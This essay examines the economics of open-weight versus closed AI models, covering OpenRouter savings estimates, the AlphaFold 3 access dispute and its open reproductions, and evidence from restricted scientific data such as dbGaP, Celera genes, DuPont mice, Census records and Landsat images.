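When people have to review the work, reliability can easily matter more than the token price. Some failures recur on every retry and others go unnoticed, so the formula may make the weaker model look better than it is.

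### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue studied how much money users could save by switching to open models. They combined OpenRouter's prices and usage from May to September 2025 with benchmark scores. Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took 96% of the revenue. Weighted by use, closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23, or 87% less. (These are prices for input tokens. If several hosts offered a model, Nagle and Yue used the lowest price.)

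They then simulated a switch from closed to open models. For each closed model in each week of the summer, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. If they found one, they moved all the closed model's tokens to it. For example, Qwen 235B answered 75% of the questions on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science, and cost $0.18 per million tokens. GPT-4.1 answered 67% and cost $2.00.

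Nagle and Yue repeated the simulation with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing among the better open models. Users would have saved between 57.4% and 80.0% of their spending, with a median of 70.6%. To estimate savings for the whole market, they multiplied the median by the $35.1 billion they expected customers to spend on language-model APIs in 2025:

0.706 × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion

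The market figure is an extrapolation based on a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Other estimates of the market's size raised the possible saving to as much as $48.3 billion. OpenRouter handled about 1% of the market or less, and Nagle and Yue say that treating its users as typical is a very strong assumption. They think OpenRouter attracts people who are unusually willing to try open models, in which case customers elsewhere could have saved an even larger share.

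The estimate is of customers' savings, most of which would be revenue lost by closed developers. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, describes it as a saving for the global AI economy, but the economy as a whole would gain only if the switch used fewer resources or led to more useful work.

Nagle and Yue acknowledge that users could also have made some of the saving without open models, by moving to newer closed models that were both better and cheaper. They estimate that if there had been no open models, users of open models would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more, partly because many open models had cheaper closed alternatives.

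### From benchmark scores to value

The $24.8 billion is a saving only if the open model is at least as useful as the closed one it replaces. Benchmarks are weak evidence of that. Nagle and Yue ran the simulation separately for each benchmark, so an open model had to win on only one test in each run. A customer who uses a model to write code has little reason to switch because another model scores higher on a science test.

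Coding is a good example of the problem. One of the four benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, consists of short problems from programming contests. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 44.9% on it, while EXAONE 4.0, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored 74.7%, according to figures Pan and colleagues took from Artificial Analysis. Yet Anthropic took in more money on OpenRouter than any other developer, with $2.7 million in one week of September 2025.

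Programming grew from 11% to more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter during 2025, according to Dataconomy. The programmers were probably paying for something contest problems don't measure, such as the ability to work through a large codebase without losing track. That seems more likely than thousands of them overlooking a much better and cheaper model.

The gap between open and closed models is wider on private benchmarks, so an open model that outperforms a closed one on a public test may not do so on a customer's own work.

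The common statement that open models deliver 90% of closed models' performance can hide a large difference in failure rates. On GPQA, the open models' average score was 89.6% of the closed models' average. If one model completes 90 of 100 tasks and another completes 81, the second has 90% of the first one's score but fails nearly twice as often.

Nagle and Yue found that open models received 63% to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and scores, and they list possible reasons. Some are good reasons to pay more, such as reliability, legal accountability and the cost of adapting software to a new model. Others are mistakes, such as believing that an open model makes a company's data public. They could not tell how much each reason contributed. Nagle told Eastwood that the $25 billion figure excludes the cost of switching.

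The estimate is therefore best read as an upper limit on what customers could have saved if those benchmarks captured everything they cared about. It is good evidence that customers paid a lot for something other than benchmark scores, but not that they wasted the money.

### OpenRouter in 2026

Open models have since come to handle most of the tokens on OpenRouter. In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, Tunguz (2026) calculated that their share was 69.1% in a week around the start of June, counting only models he could classify as open or closed. Tunguz is a venture investor, but he used OpenRouter's public data. By November the share was 71.7%, up from 26.8% a year earlier, according to SnipVote.

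Mozilla's count from the same marketplace is consistent with this. Eight of the ten most-used models in August had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight. In the week ending November 22, leading Chinese models handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

The change extends beyond OpenRouter. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open models handled 56% of tokens in August on a similar service run by the web company Vercel. Both services make it easy to change models, so customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic may have switched less.

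Token counts also exaggerate the commercial importance of open models. Some tokens were free, because companies ran promotions that raised a model's count. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) points out that some developers' tokens cost 10 to 30 times as much as others'. If closed models cost about four times as much per token as open ones, as SnipVote reports, then closed models would bring in about 61% of the money from their 28.3% of November's tokens.

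That is only a rough calculation, but the available spending data are consistent with it. On November 30, Google overtook Anthropic as the developer with the most spending on its models on OpenRouter, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). Both companies mainly sell closed models.

The best open models offer a smaller discount than the average one. On September 1, the leading open model scored three points below the leading closed one and cost 40% less, according to Mozilla. Much of the 87% discount in 2025 probably came from comparing small, cheap open models with large closed ones.

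The move to open models gives some support to Nagle and Yue's view that customers had been slow to notice them. But new open models also came out during the year, and customers may have switched because those models could do work that the older ones could not.

Spending on OpenRouter rose 7.6-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, even though the average price of a paid token fell 83%, because the number of paid tokens rose 44-fold, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Some of the growth came from new customers and new uses. Nagle and Yue's simulation kept the number of tokens fixed, so it could not show how much of the savings from a price cut customers would spend on using models more.

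## New models, products and competition built on each kind of access

Token counts and spending measure how heavily customers use a model, but not what they build with it. Companies can build products on a developer's API, and people can use downloaded weights to make new models, tools and hosting businesses.

### Two routes from a model to a product

An API is the faster way to launch a product. A startup can sell a legal research assistant built on someone else's model, paying for each token, without owning a GPU. If nobody buys the product, the startup has no idle hardware to pay for. It can also build on the strongest publicly available models, whose developers don't release the weights.

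A startup that builds on a model's API depends on a supplier that can raise prices, retire the model or launch a competing product. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in *Competition, Innovation, and Research* that model developers might cut off API access to startups that threaten them.

Changing suppliers also gets harder as APIs do more of the work. Mozilla AI's *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* gives the example of OpenAI's API, which can carry a model's hidden reasoning from one step of a task to the next and condense the older parts of a long conversation. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. But OpenAI encrypts the stored reasoning, so a customer who moves to another company's model can take only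 the visible text. Mozilla AI has an interest in this complaint because it is building a tool for managing models from different suppliers.

Working with weights takes more skill and either hardware or a hosting company, but it lets the user make a new model and, if the license allows, sell or publish it. Nvidia's compressed version of Mistral and the mathematics model Llemma were both made this way. Published weights also made the hosting market possible. DeepInfra and its competitors can sell access to DeepSeek's models only because DeepSeek published the weights.

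### Counting what people build

The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists many of the models that people have derived from others, known as "children". In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) collected monthly counts of children for 95 open-weight models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team, from July 2023 to October 2025. The average monthly count for a model was about 23, the median was 8 and the highest was 534. A few popular models attract much of the activity, which pulls the average far above the median.

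Jamison and Yu treat the number of models derived from a model as the number of developers building on it, but one person can upload many derivatives. The count also gives a useful medical model the same weight as a compressed copy that nobody runs. It leaves out private work, such as a model that a hospital tunes on its own patient records.

Download counts are no better a measure. A test program that fetches the same file every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers.

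Products built on an API leave no comparable public record, because companies don't have to disclose which model they use. Spending on APIs, which Nagle and Yue put at $35.1 billion for 2025, is a rough substitute, but what companies pay for models can differ widely from what they earn from products.

Jamison and Yu also cite a GitHub count of more than 65,000 generative AI projects in 2023, up 248% in a year. The count doesn't separate projects that call an API from those that run downloaded weights. None of these figures shows which route leads to more innovation.

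### AlphaFold 3 behind a server

The protein model AlphaFold allows a more direct comparison, because Google DeepMind released one version openly and initially kept the next on its own server. Researchers extended the open code of AlphaFold 2, which predicts proteins' shapes, to design new proteins and predict how proteins fit together. DeepMind also helped publish a database of more than 200 million predicted structures, which biologists could use without running the model.

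AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind described the model in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, which Nature published on May 8, 2024. It did not release the code or the weights. Scientists could use the model for non-commercial work through a free website, which limited them to ten predictions a day and a restricted choice of small molecules. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company in the same corporate group, had full access and the right to use the model commercially, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*.

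Six days later, ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in a letter to Nature, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They complained that the website did not accept new druglike molecules, so outside researchers could not test one of the AlphaFold3 paper's central claims. The paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the program in ordinary language and symbols, but they expected that turning it into working software would take months. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

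Nature's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code, for reasons including biosecurity. It then asks for alternatives such as pseudocode, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by May 28, according to ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*. By then DeepMind had promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It also raised the daily limit to 20.

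A laboratory that wanted to know which of 100 proteins bind to each other would have to test 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2). This would take 495 days at ten predictions a day, or 248 days at 20. One reader of Retraction Watch thought the complaint was ridiculous, since a dozen students with their own accounts could run about 7,000 predictions a month. At that rate, the laboratory would finish in about three weeks. Extra accounts would indeed allow more predictions, but not for molecules that the website would not accept.

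### Code, weights and reproductions

DeepMind released the code for running AlphaFold 3 in November 2024 (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Addendum*) and began letting academics request the weights. Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, limits the weights to non-commercial organizations and leaves approval to Google. Recipients can't pass the weights to other organizations or use the model's predictions to train a similar model. Each copy carries an identifier that links it to the request, so Google could trace a leak. Understanding AI reports that scientists can't fine-tune the model either.

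Google's pages list two different licenses for the AlphaFold 3 code. The request form lists a Creative Commons license that forbids commercial use, while the documentation published with the code, titled *AlphaFold 3*, lists Apache 2.0, which permits it. A company gains little from Apache 2.0 because it still can't use the weights and would have to train its own.

Other groups had already started doing that. The startup Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and an MIT laboratory released Boltz-1 in November. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, built a version called Protenix. OpenFold, a consortium led from Columbia University with funding from drug companies, released a preview of OpenFold3 on October 28, 2025.

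| Release | Time after the AlphaFold 3 paper | What outsiders got | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 website | Same day | 10 predictions a day, later 20 and then 30 | No |
| Chai-1 | 4 months | Weights and code to run the model | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| AlphaFold 3 code and weights | 6 months | Code for anyone, weights for approved academics | Not with the weights |
| Boltz-1 | 6 months | Weights and code to run, train and fine-tune the model | Yes |
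| Protenix | Within months | A reproduction of the model | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| OpenFold3 preview | Nearly 18 months | A reproduction of the model, released openly | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |

The license for Protenix comes from OFoldX, a project that converted its weights. *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* reports that the website's limit had reached 30 a day by July 2025.

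The new models came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy. Chai Discovery reported a 77% success rate on PoseBusters, a test of how well a model places small molecules on proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. The Boltz-1 team found its model as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a varied set of structures, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures*. However, Stephanie Wankowicz, who co-wrote the protest letter, said in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that earlier reproductions were close but not very precise. In the same article, Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, blamed small technical settings that DeepMind had not written down.

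### Delay, duplicated work and commercial use

Academics waited about six months for weights they could run themselves. The delay mattered to doctoral students but had only a modest effect on the field as a whole. Drug companies had more to lose because DeepMind's terms still excluded them, but they could use Boltz-1 in the same month that academics got the original weights. The restriction therefore delayed commercial work outside Alphabet by months rather than years.

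The delay was short partly because AlphaFold 3 was unusually easy to rebuild. DeepMind had published detailed pseudocode, and all the scientific datasets behind the model were public. The Boltz-1 team needed only four months. OpenAI and Anthropic publish nothing comparable about their leading language models, so other companies have to develop competitors without that information.

The duplicated work was expensive. According to Understanding AI, OpenFold had used roughly $17 million of donated computing by December 2025, including about $15 million to create training data. Three other groups built their own versions. If DeepMind had published everything in May 2024, the groups could have spent at least some of their time and money on improvements.

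Only part of the $17 million should be counted as a cost of restricted access. OpenFold had also rebuilt AlphaFold 2, whose weights were public, because DeepMind had withheld the training code and some processed data. OpenFold would probably have done much of the same work on AlphaFold 3 even if DeepMind had released the weights immediately.

Some of the duplication was useful too. While rebuilding AlphaFold 2, the OpenFold team found that the model reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of its training time. Meta then used parts of OpenFold in its own protein model. The MIT team changed the methods it copied and kept the changes that most improved accuracy.

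Drug companies have since done work with OpenFold3 that DeepMind's website could not support. Only about 2% of the public protein structures used in training include a druglike molecule, whereas drug companies have thousands of such structures in private. Five companies agreed to train OpenFold3 on theirs without showing them to each other:

1. Each company trains a copy of the model on 4,000 to 8,000 of its own structures.
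2. Apheris, a Berlin company that runs the project, combines the trained copies into one model.
3. Each company receives the combined model and trains it again.

The combined model learns from about 20,000 structures, and the data stays with its owners. A developer could offer something similar with a closed model, but either the drug companies would have to hand over their data or the developer would have to give them a copy of the weights.

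The AlphaFold case is only one example, and nobody knows what would have happened if DeepMind had released everything at once. Restricting the model may have increased competition, since it started a race to build versions companies could use. If AlphaFold 3 had been open, drug companies might have had less reason to pay for an alternative.

### What a developer gains from openness

Jamison and Yu studied why a company would give a model away. They scored each of their 95 models from 0 to 1 on openness, averaging six ratings that covered the weights, license, training data, design, and freedom to fine-tune and run the model. They then estimated how openness affects the number of developers who build on a model:

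ln(sⱼ / s₀) = 11.1q + 6.45O − 14.9qO + other terms

Here sⱼ is the share of developers who choose model j, and s₀ is the share who choose none. O is the openness score, and q is the model's quality, measured by the Artificial Analysis index on a scale from 0 to 1. The other terms include price.

The effect of openness depends on a model's quality. Raising the openness score by 0.1 increases a model's share relative to the outside option (sⱼ / s₀) by about 48% at median quality (0.169), but reduces it by about 19% for the best model in the data (0.575). Jamison and Yu suggest that stronger models are too large for most people to run, so the freedom to adapt them attracts fewer users, but they did not test this explanation.

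A model's developer may also learn from what others build with it. In a second calculation, Jamison and Yu compared 62 pairs of successive models and found that having 100 additional downstream developers was associated with a quality score about 0.05 higher in the next model. That is a large gain, but the estimate is uncertain because it comes from few pairs and is statistically significant only at the 10% level. A fast-growing company could also have attracted more developers and built better models without one causing the other.

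The last step assumes that developers choose the level of openness that pays best. At that point, the cost of opening a model slightly more equals the benefit:

marginal cost = φX₁ + νX₂

X₁ reflects the extra users a developer gains now, and φ is the value of each user to the developer. X₂ reflects the expected improvement in its next model, and ν is the value of that improvement. Jamison and Yu found that short-term benefits covered less than half the cost. Qwen was the only one of the four main developers whose estimated short-term benefit was clearly above zero. They conclude that developers open their models mainly for long-term gains.

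This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the result depends heavily on an assumed value of φ. Jamison and Yu had no data on what openness costs a developer, so they assumed that φ was 2.5 and chose the costs that best explained how open the models were. When they used those costs to estimate φ, they got 0.03, about 80 times lower than the value they had assumed. They tried repeating the two steps until the values agreed, but the calculation was unstable.

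All 95 models also received the full score for publishing their weights. They differed in their licenses, training data and other openness ratings, so the study compares more open models with less open ones. Its results can't show what Meta or DeepSeek would have earned by keeping their weights private. Jamison and Yu acknowledge that they left out competition among closed developers.

### Adoption and competition

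The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, published a more enthusiastic report in 2025. Meta commissioned it while promoting its own open-weight Llama models. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) summarizes the findings. About 63% of companies were using open models, and 89% of organizations that used AI had open-source AI somewhere in their systems. Two-thirds of organizations said open-source AI was cheaper to deploy than the alternatives.

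These figures show that open-source AI is widely used, but not how much it adds. An organization that runs one small open model and uses GPT for everything else counts toward the 89%. Nagle, who is also the foundation's advising chief economist, cites his own research linking contributions to open-source software with more new startups. But he lists whether open AI leads to more startups or patents as a question for future research.

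Nagle also describes how other companies, especially chipmakers, began contributing more to the PyTorch library after Meta handed it to the Linux Foundation. This is evidence that businesses will invest in a shared tool when no competitor controls it. But a library is easier to share than a model, because many companies can improve the same code, while a new version of a large model usually requires one expensive training run.

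NTIA was more cautious. It expected open weights to help small companies enter the market for AI products, but not to change competition among developers of the most advanced models, because training them costs too much. Meta alone expected to spend more than $7 billion on GPUs in 2024, while the US government's plan for a national research resource had a proposed budget of $2.6 billion over six years.

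NTIA also warned that open weights could make the market look more competitive than it is. Hundreds of companies might sell products based on Llama while Meta and a few others controlled the computing power and expertise needed to build the next model. A popular open model, like a popular closed one, could also spread its flaws to many products.

Part of NTIA's forecast now looks too pessimistic. Chinese developers have since released open-weight models that trail the leading closed ones by months, and open models handle most tokens on OpenRouter. But NTIA was right that weights alone don't let a small company build a frontier model, and the strongest open models still come from companies with a lot of money and hardware.

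### Who pays for the next model

Critics of openness worry that free weights will reduce the revenue that pays for frontier research. Suppose a developer spends $100 million to train a model, expects to sell 100 trillion tokens, and pays $0.50 per million tokens to run it. It has to charge at least $1.50 per million to break even. If it publishes the weights, a hosting company with the same running costs can make a profit at $0.60. The developer must then cut its price or find another way to pay for training.

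NTIA listed weaker incentives for expensive research as a possible risk of relying on open models. Jamison and Yu cite theoretical work in which openness helps competitors so much that developers invest less. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as writing that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI sells closed models, so it would lose business in such a world.

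Developers' choices are better evidence. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models but keep their most capable ones closed, which suggests they expect to earn more that way, though they also cite safety. Moonshot requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement before they sell Kimi K3, so even a developer that favors open weights seems to worry about being undercut.

AlphaFold also brought Google more prestige than revenue. Demis Hassabis's decision to make it widely available for free reportedly caused friction inside the company, according to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed* (2026). DeepMind has since dissolved the AlphaFold team. Scientists interviewed for the article thought DeepMind had simply finished the job it set itself. One of them, John Moult, expected little harm to the field because other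 groups were continuing the work. Those groups could continue because they had their own code and weights.

Supporters of openness reply that a developer that publishes its model's weights can still make money in other ways. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that publishing the weights would let other companies serve those customers on their own hardware. Moonshot could still sell subscriptions and API access, and the model would reach far more people.

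Other developers have different reasons to give models away. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can profit when customers run Qwen on its machines. Meta said in 2024 that selling access to models was not its business. It published Llama while spending billions on GPUs, so open weights don't rule out heavy investment. But most of Meta's money came from advertising, and a company that sells only models may not be able to invest that heavily and still give them away.

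OpenFold's users share the cost instead. Its 37 members split $17 million of computing, or about $460,000 each, which Understanding AI describes as cheaper than licensing a model from a commercial supplier. Members also get early access and a vote on research priorities. The arrangement works because drug companies make their money from drugs and don't want to depend on Google for a tool they all need. It would be harder to organize for a general language model, which costs far more to train and whose users have much less in common.

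The effect on research as a whole also depends on what customers do with the money they save by switching to open models. If they spend it on new products or on adapting open models, investment shifts from a few laboratories to many companies. If they keep it as profit, less money is available to train the next generation of models. Nagle and Yue estimate the savings but not how customers would use them. Economists have measured the effect of access on later research more directly in genetics and laboratory mouse research.

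## Evidence from controlled-access scientific data

Scientists have worked under access restrictions for decades. Many get sensitive data from a controlled-access repository, which gives records only to approved researchers who accept its conditions. Others had to negotiate with a company for a gene sequence or a laboratory mouse. In some cases the restrictions changed within a few years, so economists could measure what happened to later research.

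### One application to dbGaP

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which holds genetic and health data from research volunteers. One recent deposit comes from *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* (2026), a study of repeated miscarriages in which the embryo had the normal number of chromosomes. Suppose a professor at another university wants to reanalyze the study's genome sequences.

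NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* requires applicants to be permanent employees at about the level of a professor, or senior researchers with similar responsibilities. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers can't apply, but they can work on the data under someone with approval.

The professor requests data by consent group, meaning the participants who accepted the same limits on how scientists may use their data. Some participants may have agreed to any health research and others only to research on one disease. According to the *GaP FAQ Archive* from NCBI, the NIH center that manages dbGaP, the professor also uses the form to explain the project in up to 2,000 characters, summarize it for non-specialists, and name colleagues and the university's IT director. A collaborator at another university must submit a separate request. Some datasets also require approval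 from an ethics board.

An official at the professor's university then has to sign the request. Since January 25, 2025, NIH has required researchers to keep new or renewed dbGaP data on computer systems that meet a US government security standard, NIST SP 800-171. The University of California, San Diego won't sign a request until the laboratory's systems comply, according to its *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*. This may be the hardest step for a small institution.

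Next, an NIH committee checks whether the project fits the participants' consent. It may ask for more information if the purpose is unclear or the research could stigmatize a group. Common reasons for rejection include a project that doesn't match the consent, inadequate ethics approval and simple mistakes, such as applicants naming themselves as the IT director.

If the committee approves the request, the professor can download the data for free and use it for a year. The professor then has to report on the project and either renew the request or close the project and confirm that the university has destroyed the data. A researcher who does neither may lose access to all dbGaP data and be unable to reapply for a time.

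### Delays and approvals

NIH's data access committees often decide quickly. A 2017 entry in NCBI's archive gives their average review time as two weeks. One commenter in NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management* wrote that several committees decided within three business days, but that cancer researchers had been waiting two months.

Getting controlled-access data often takes months. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014) surveyed genetic researchers, 80 of whom had obtained dbGaP data. Thirty had received it within three months of starting their first application, and another 30 in three to four months. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (2019) reports that a straightforward request to a controlled repository takes two to three months. One request to a Canadian partner took more than six months and needed approval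 from Canada's finance ministry.

Some of the delay comes from researchers' own institutions. In the 2014 survey, 16% of dbGaP users needed a full ethics review and 38% a faster one, while 35% needed none because their institution waived the review or did not require one.

Repositories approve most of the requests they receive. Between November 2012 and October 2016, the US National Cancer Institute approved 199 of 215 requests for data from one large screening trial and 214 of 240 for another, according to *Data sharing in clinical trials*. The institute turned down most of the others because the data could not answer the proposed question. These rates exclude students who could not apply and researchers put off by the paperwork, so they are weak evidence of how much research the rules prevent.

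By July 2018, NIH had approved 42,292 requests for dbGaP data and identified 38 violations of its rules, or about one for every 1,100 approvals, according to NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. Other violations may have gone undetected.

NIH has since tightened its rules. In April 2025, it barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access data. It has also proposed requiring controlled access for more kinds of human data, including facial images and individual records from clinical trials, according to COSSA's *NIH Requests Public Input on New Human Data Protection Policies*.

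### UK Biobank's move to remote analysis

UK Biobank, a British charity, holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers. University and company researchers around the world can apply to use it for health research, and they have published thousands of papers with it. For years, approved researchers downloaded the data to their own computers. UK Biobank opened an online analysis platform in 2021 and made it the default way to access the data in 2024. Researchers now run their programs on the platform, pay for the computing they use, and can download results but generally not individual records.

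UK Biobank's move from downloads to a platform resembles the change from downloading a model's weights to using the model through an API. UK Biobank can monitor activity on its platform and cut off a user, whereas it had to trust researchers to protect or delete downloaded copies. Researchers no longer have to store an enormous collection of genomes, but they depend on the platform's prices, software and continued operation.

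But users of the platform can still examine individual records and run new kinds of analysis on them. An ordinary AI API doesn't give comparable access to a model. The closest equivalent is the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers run remote experiments on the internals of open-weight models.

UK Biobank's move in 2024 to stop letting researchers keep copies of its data could help show what researchers lose when they can't. Comparing the number of papers published before and after the change would not be enough, because UK Biobank was also adding new data, including whole genomes, which would attract more research however it provided access.

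### Four changes in access

Economists have studied four other cases in which access became easier. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) examined human genes that for a time were available only from the company Celera. *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) studied genetically engineered mice. *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) examined confidential US Census records. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) studied images from NASA's Landsat satellites.

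| Case | Original restriction | What changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celera genes | License terms on 1,682 genes | The public genome project sequenced the same genes in 2002 or 2003 | Other genes, and the same genes before and after |
| Engineered mice | DuPont's licenses for two kinds of mice | Agreements in 1998 and 1999 simplified access for academics | Mice made by other methods |
| Census records | Researchers had to travel to a secure site | 31 local centers opened between 1994 and 2019 | Similar economists without a center at their university |
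| Landsat images | Fees and limits on sharing | Images became cheaper and easier to share, and free online in 2008 | Research on almost 3,000 locations as access improved |

Only the Celera genes and the Landsat images became fully open. DuPont kept its patents on the mice, and the Census Bureau kept strict control of its records.

### The amount of research

Celera raced the public Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA and published an incomplete draft in 2001. Anyone who promised not to redistribute or commercialize the data could view it for free, and academics could publish research based on it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities and nonprofits paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. A company that wanted to sell a test based on one of Celera's genes had to negotiate a license, even though everyone knew the public project would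 release the same genes by 2003.

Scientists published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene between 2001 and 2009, compared with 2.1 on each gene that the public project had sequenced in 2001. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. But the public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical importance, so Celera's genes were probably less promising on average. When Williams adjusted for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, the difference in papers per gene fell from 0.88 to 0.33.

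Williams also compared each gene with itself over time, using this equation:

papers on gene g in year y = gene effect + year effect + β × C + error

C is 1 while Celera alone has sequenced the gene and 0 otherwise. The gene effect accounts for lasting differences between genes, such as medical importance, and the year effect accounts for changes that affect all genes, such as research funding. The estimate of β is −0.109, so Celera's terms were associated with about 0.11 fewer papers per gene per year, or 45% of the average of 0.244.

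A third test used only Celera's genes, comparing the 1,047 that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. The two groups had attracted similar numbers of papers before 2001. Annual publications on them soon became similar again, but scientists still knew of fewer links between human traits and the genes released in 2003. Williams could not rule out that the extra year of restriction had led scientists to lose a full year of research that they never made up.

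Across all the tests, Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%. Some of that work may have moved to other genes instead of disappearing, in which case science as a whole lost less. Publications also rose in the first year after a gene became public, which is fast for biology. Part of the increase may have come from scientists finding the gene more easily in the public database.

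The estimate also leaves out any benefit from Celera's competition with the public genome project. After Celera formed in 1998, the public project moved its target for finishing the genome from 2005 to 2003. Scientists may therefore have gained more from earlier sequencing than they lost because of Celera's terms.

Celera's terms formally let academics use its data freely, but may still have discouraged them from doing so. One scientist told Williams that she didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies that wanted to negotiate a license had to describe their ideas to Celera, a potential competitor that was developing its own genetic tests.

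The mouse study supports the view that license terms can hold back research. DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox mice, in which scientists can alter a gene in chosen tissues, and on Onco mice, which are prone to cancer. Academics had to buy costly licenses and report to DuPont every year. After DuPont's agreements with NIH, they filled out a one-page form and paid a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

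Aghion and colleagues counted later citations to the papers that first described 2,171 kinds of mice. Scientists customarily cite the original paper when they use a mouse, so citations are a reasonable measure of use. The study mainly compared Cre-lox and Onco mice with "knock-out" mice, which are made by disabling a gene and which academics could already use without such restrictions. In an earlier version of the study, annual citations to the Cre-lox and Onco mice rose by 30% relative to the comparison mice. The increase was 22% in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period, and 43% after that. Only 130 of the mice were Cre-lox or Onco mice, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

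The Census study measures a narrower effect, because the confidentiality rules stayed the same and only the distance to a research center changed. Researchers had to work in a secure room with a Census employee on site, and officials reviewed results before releasing them. According to the Miami Herald, one newer center, in Pittsburgh, is a windowless basement room with ten computers, and researchers need a badge and an FBI background check to enter.

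When a center opened at a university, empirical economists there increased their use of the confidential data by 116% to 118% of the sample average. They also published about 18% more papers in top journals than similar economists elsewhere. Nagaraj and Tranchero adjusted for differences between individual researchers and for trends at universities of similar rank. They got consistent results when they compared these economists with colleagues in theoretical fields, who had much less use for the data.

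The 18% increase is surprisingly large, given how few economists used the records. Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, found that only 589 of 91,570 economics papers from 1991 to 2019 were based on them. Nagaraj and Tranchero think much of the benefit came from economists who learned from colleagues' findings and methods without using the records themselves. The effect disappeared in departments where nobody used the records, which supports that explanation. The estimate therefore includes the value of having experienced users nearby, which a remote service might not provide.

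### New topics and new researchers

Research on the mice became more varied, rather than the same laboratories just doing more of their existing work. In the earlier version of the study, citations by senior scientists who had not previously cited a given mouse rose by 38%. Citations by those who had already cited it rose by 13%, which could have been due to chance. Keywords new to research on a given mouse increased by 26%, while the use of familiar ones hardly changed.

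This pattern makes sense if the main obstacle was the upfront cost of a license. A laboratory that already had one could continue its research, but a laboratory without one had little reason to pay for it just to try an idea that might fail. The new access rules helped most with these exploratory projects.

Landsat's history supports the same conclusion. Scientists once had to buy its satellite images, often for hundreds of dollars each, but since 2008 the US Geological Survey has provided them free online. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* reports that downloads increased greatly and scientific use expanded rapidly. Computers and image-analysis software were also improving, so the price change probably doesn't explain all the growth.

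Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan examined about 24,000 Landsat papers by more than 34,000 scientists. Easier access to the satellite images increased the quantity and quality of this research and particularly helped scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions. The newcomers tended to study neglected regions close to home and to introduce new topics. A scientist in a wealthy department could have bought the images anyway, but might not have studied those places.

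Established economists have remained the main users of Census records. Of the papers that used these records, 59% had an author who had already published in one of the five leading journals, compared with 38% of other papers. An administrator told Nagaraj and colleagues that a one-hour commute was enough to stop a researcher from applying. Opening more centers increased use, but people with time, money and a well-connected university kept their advantage.

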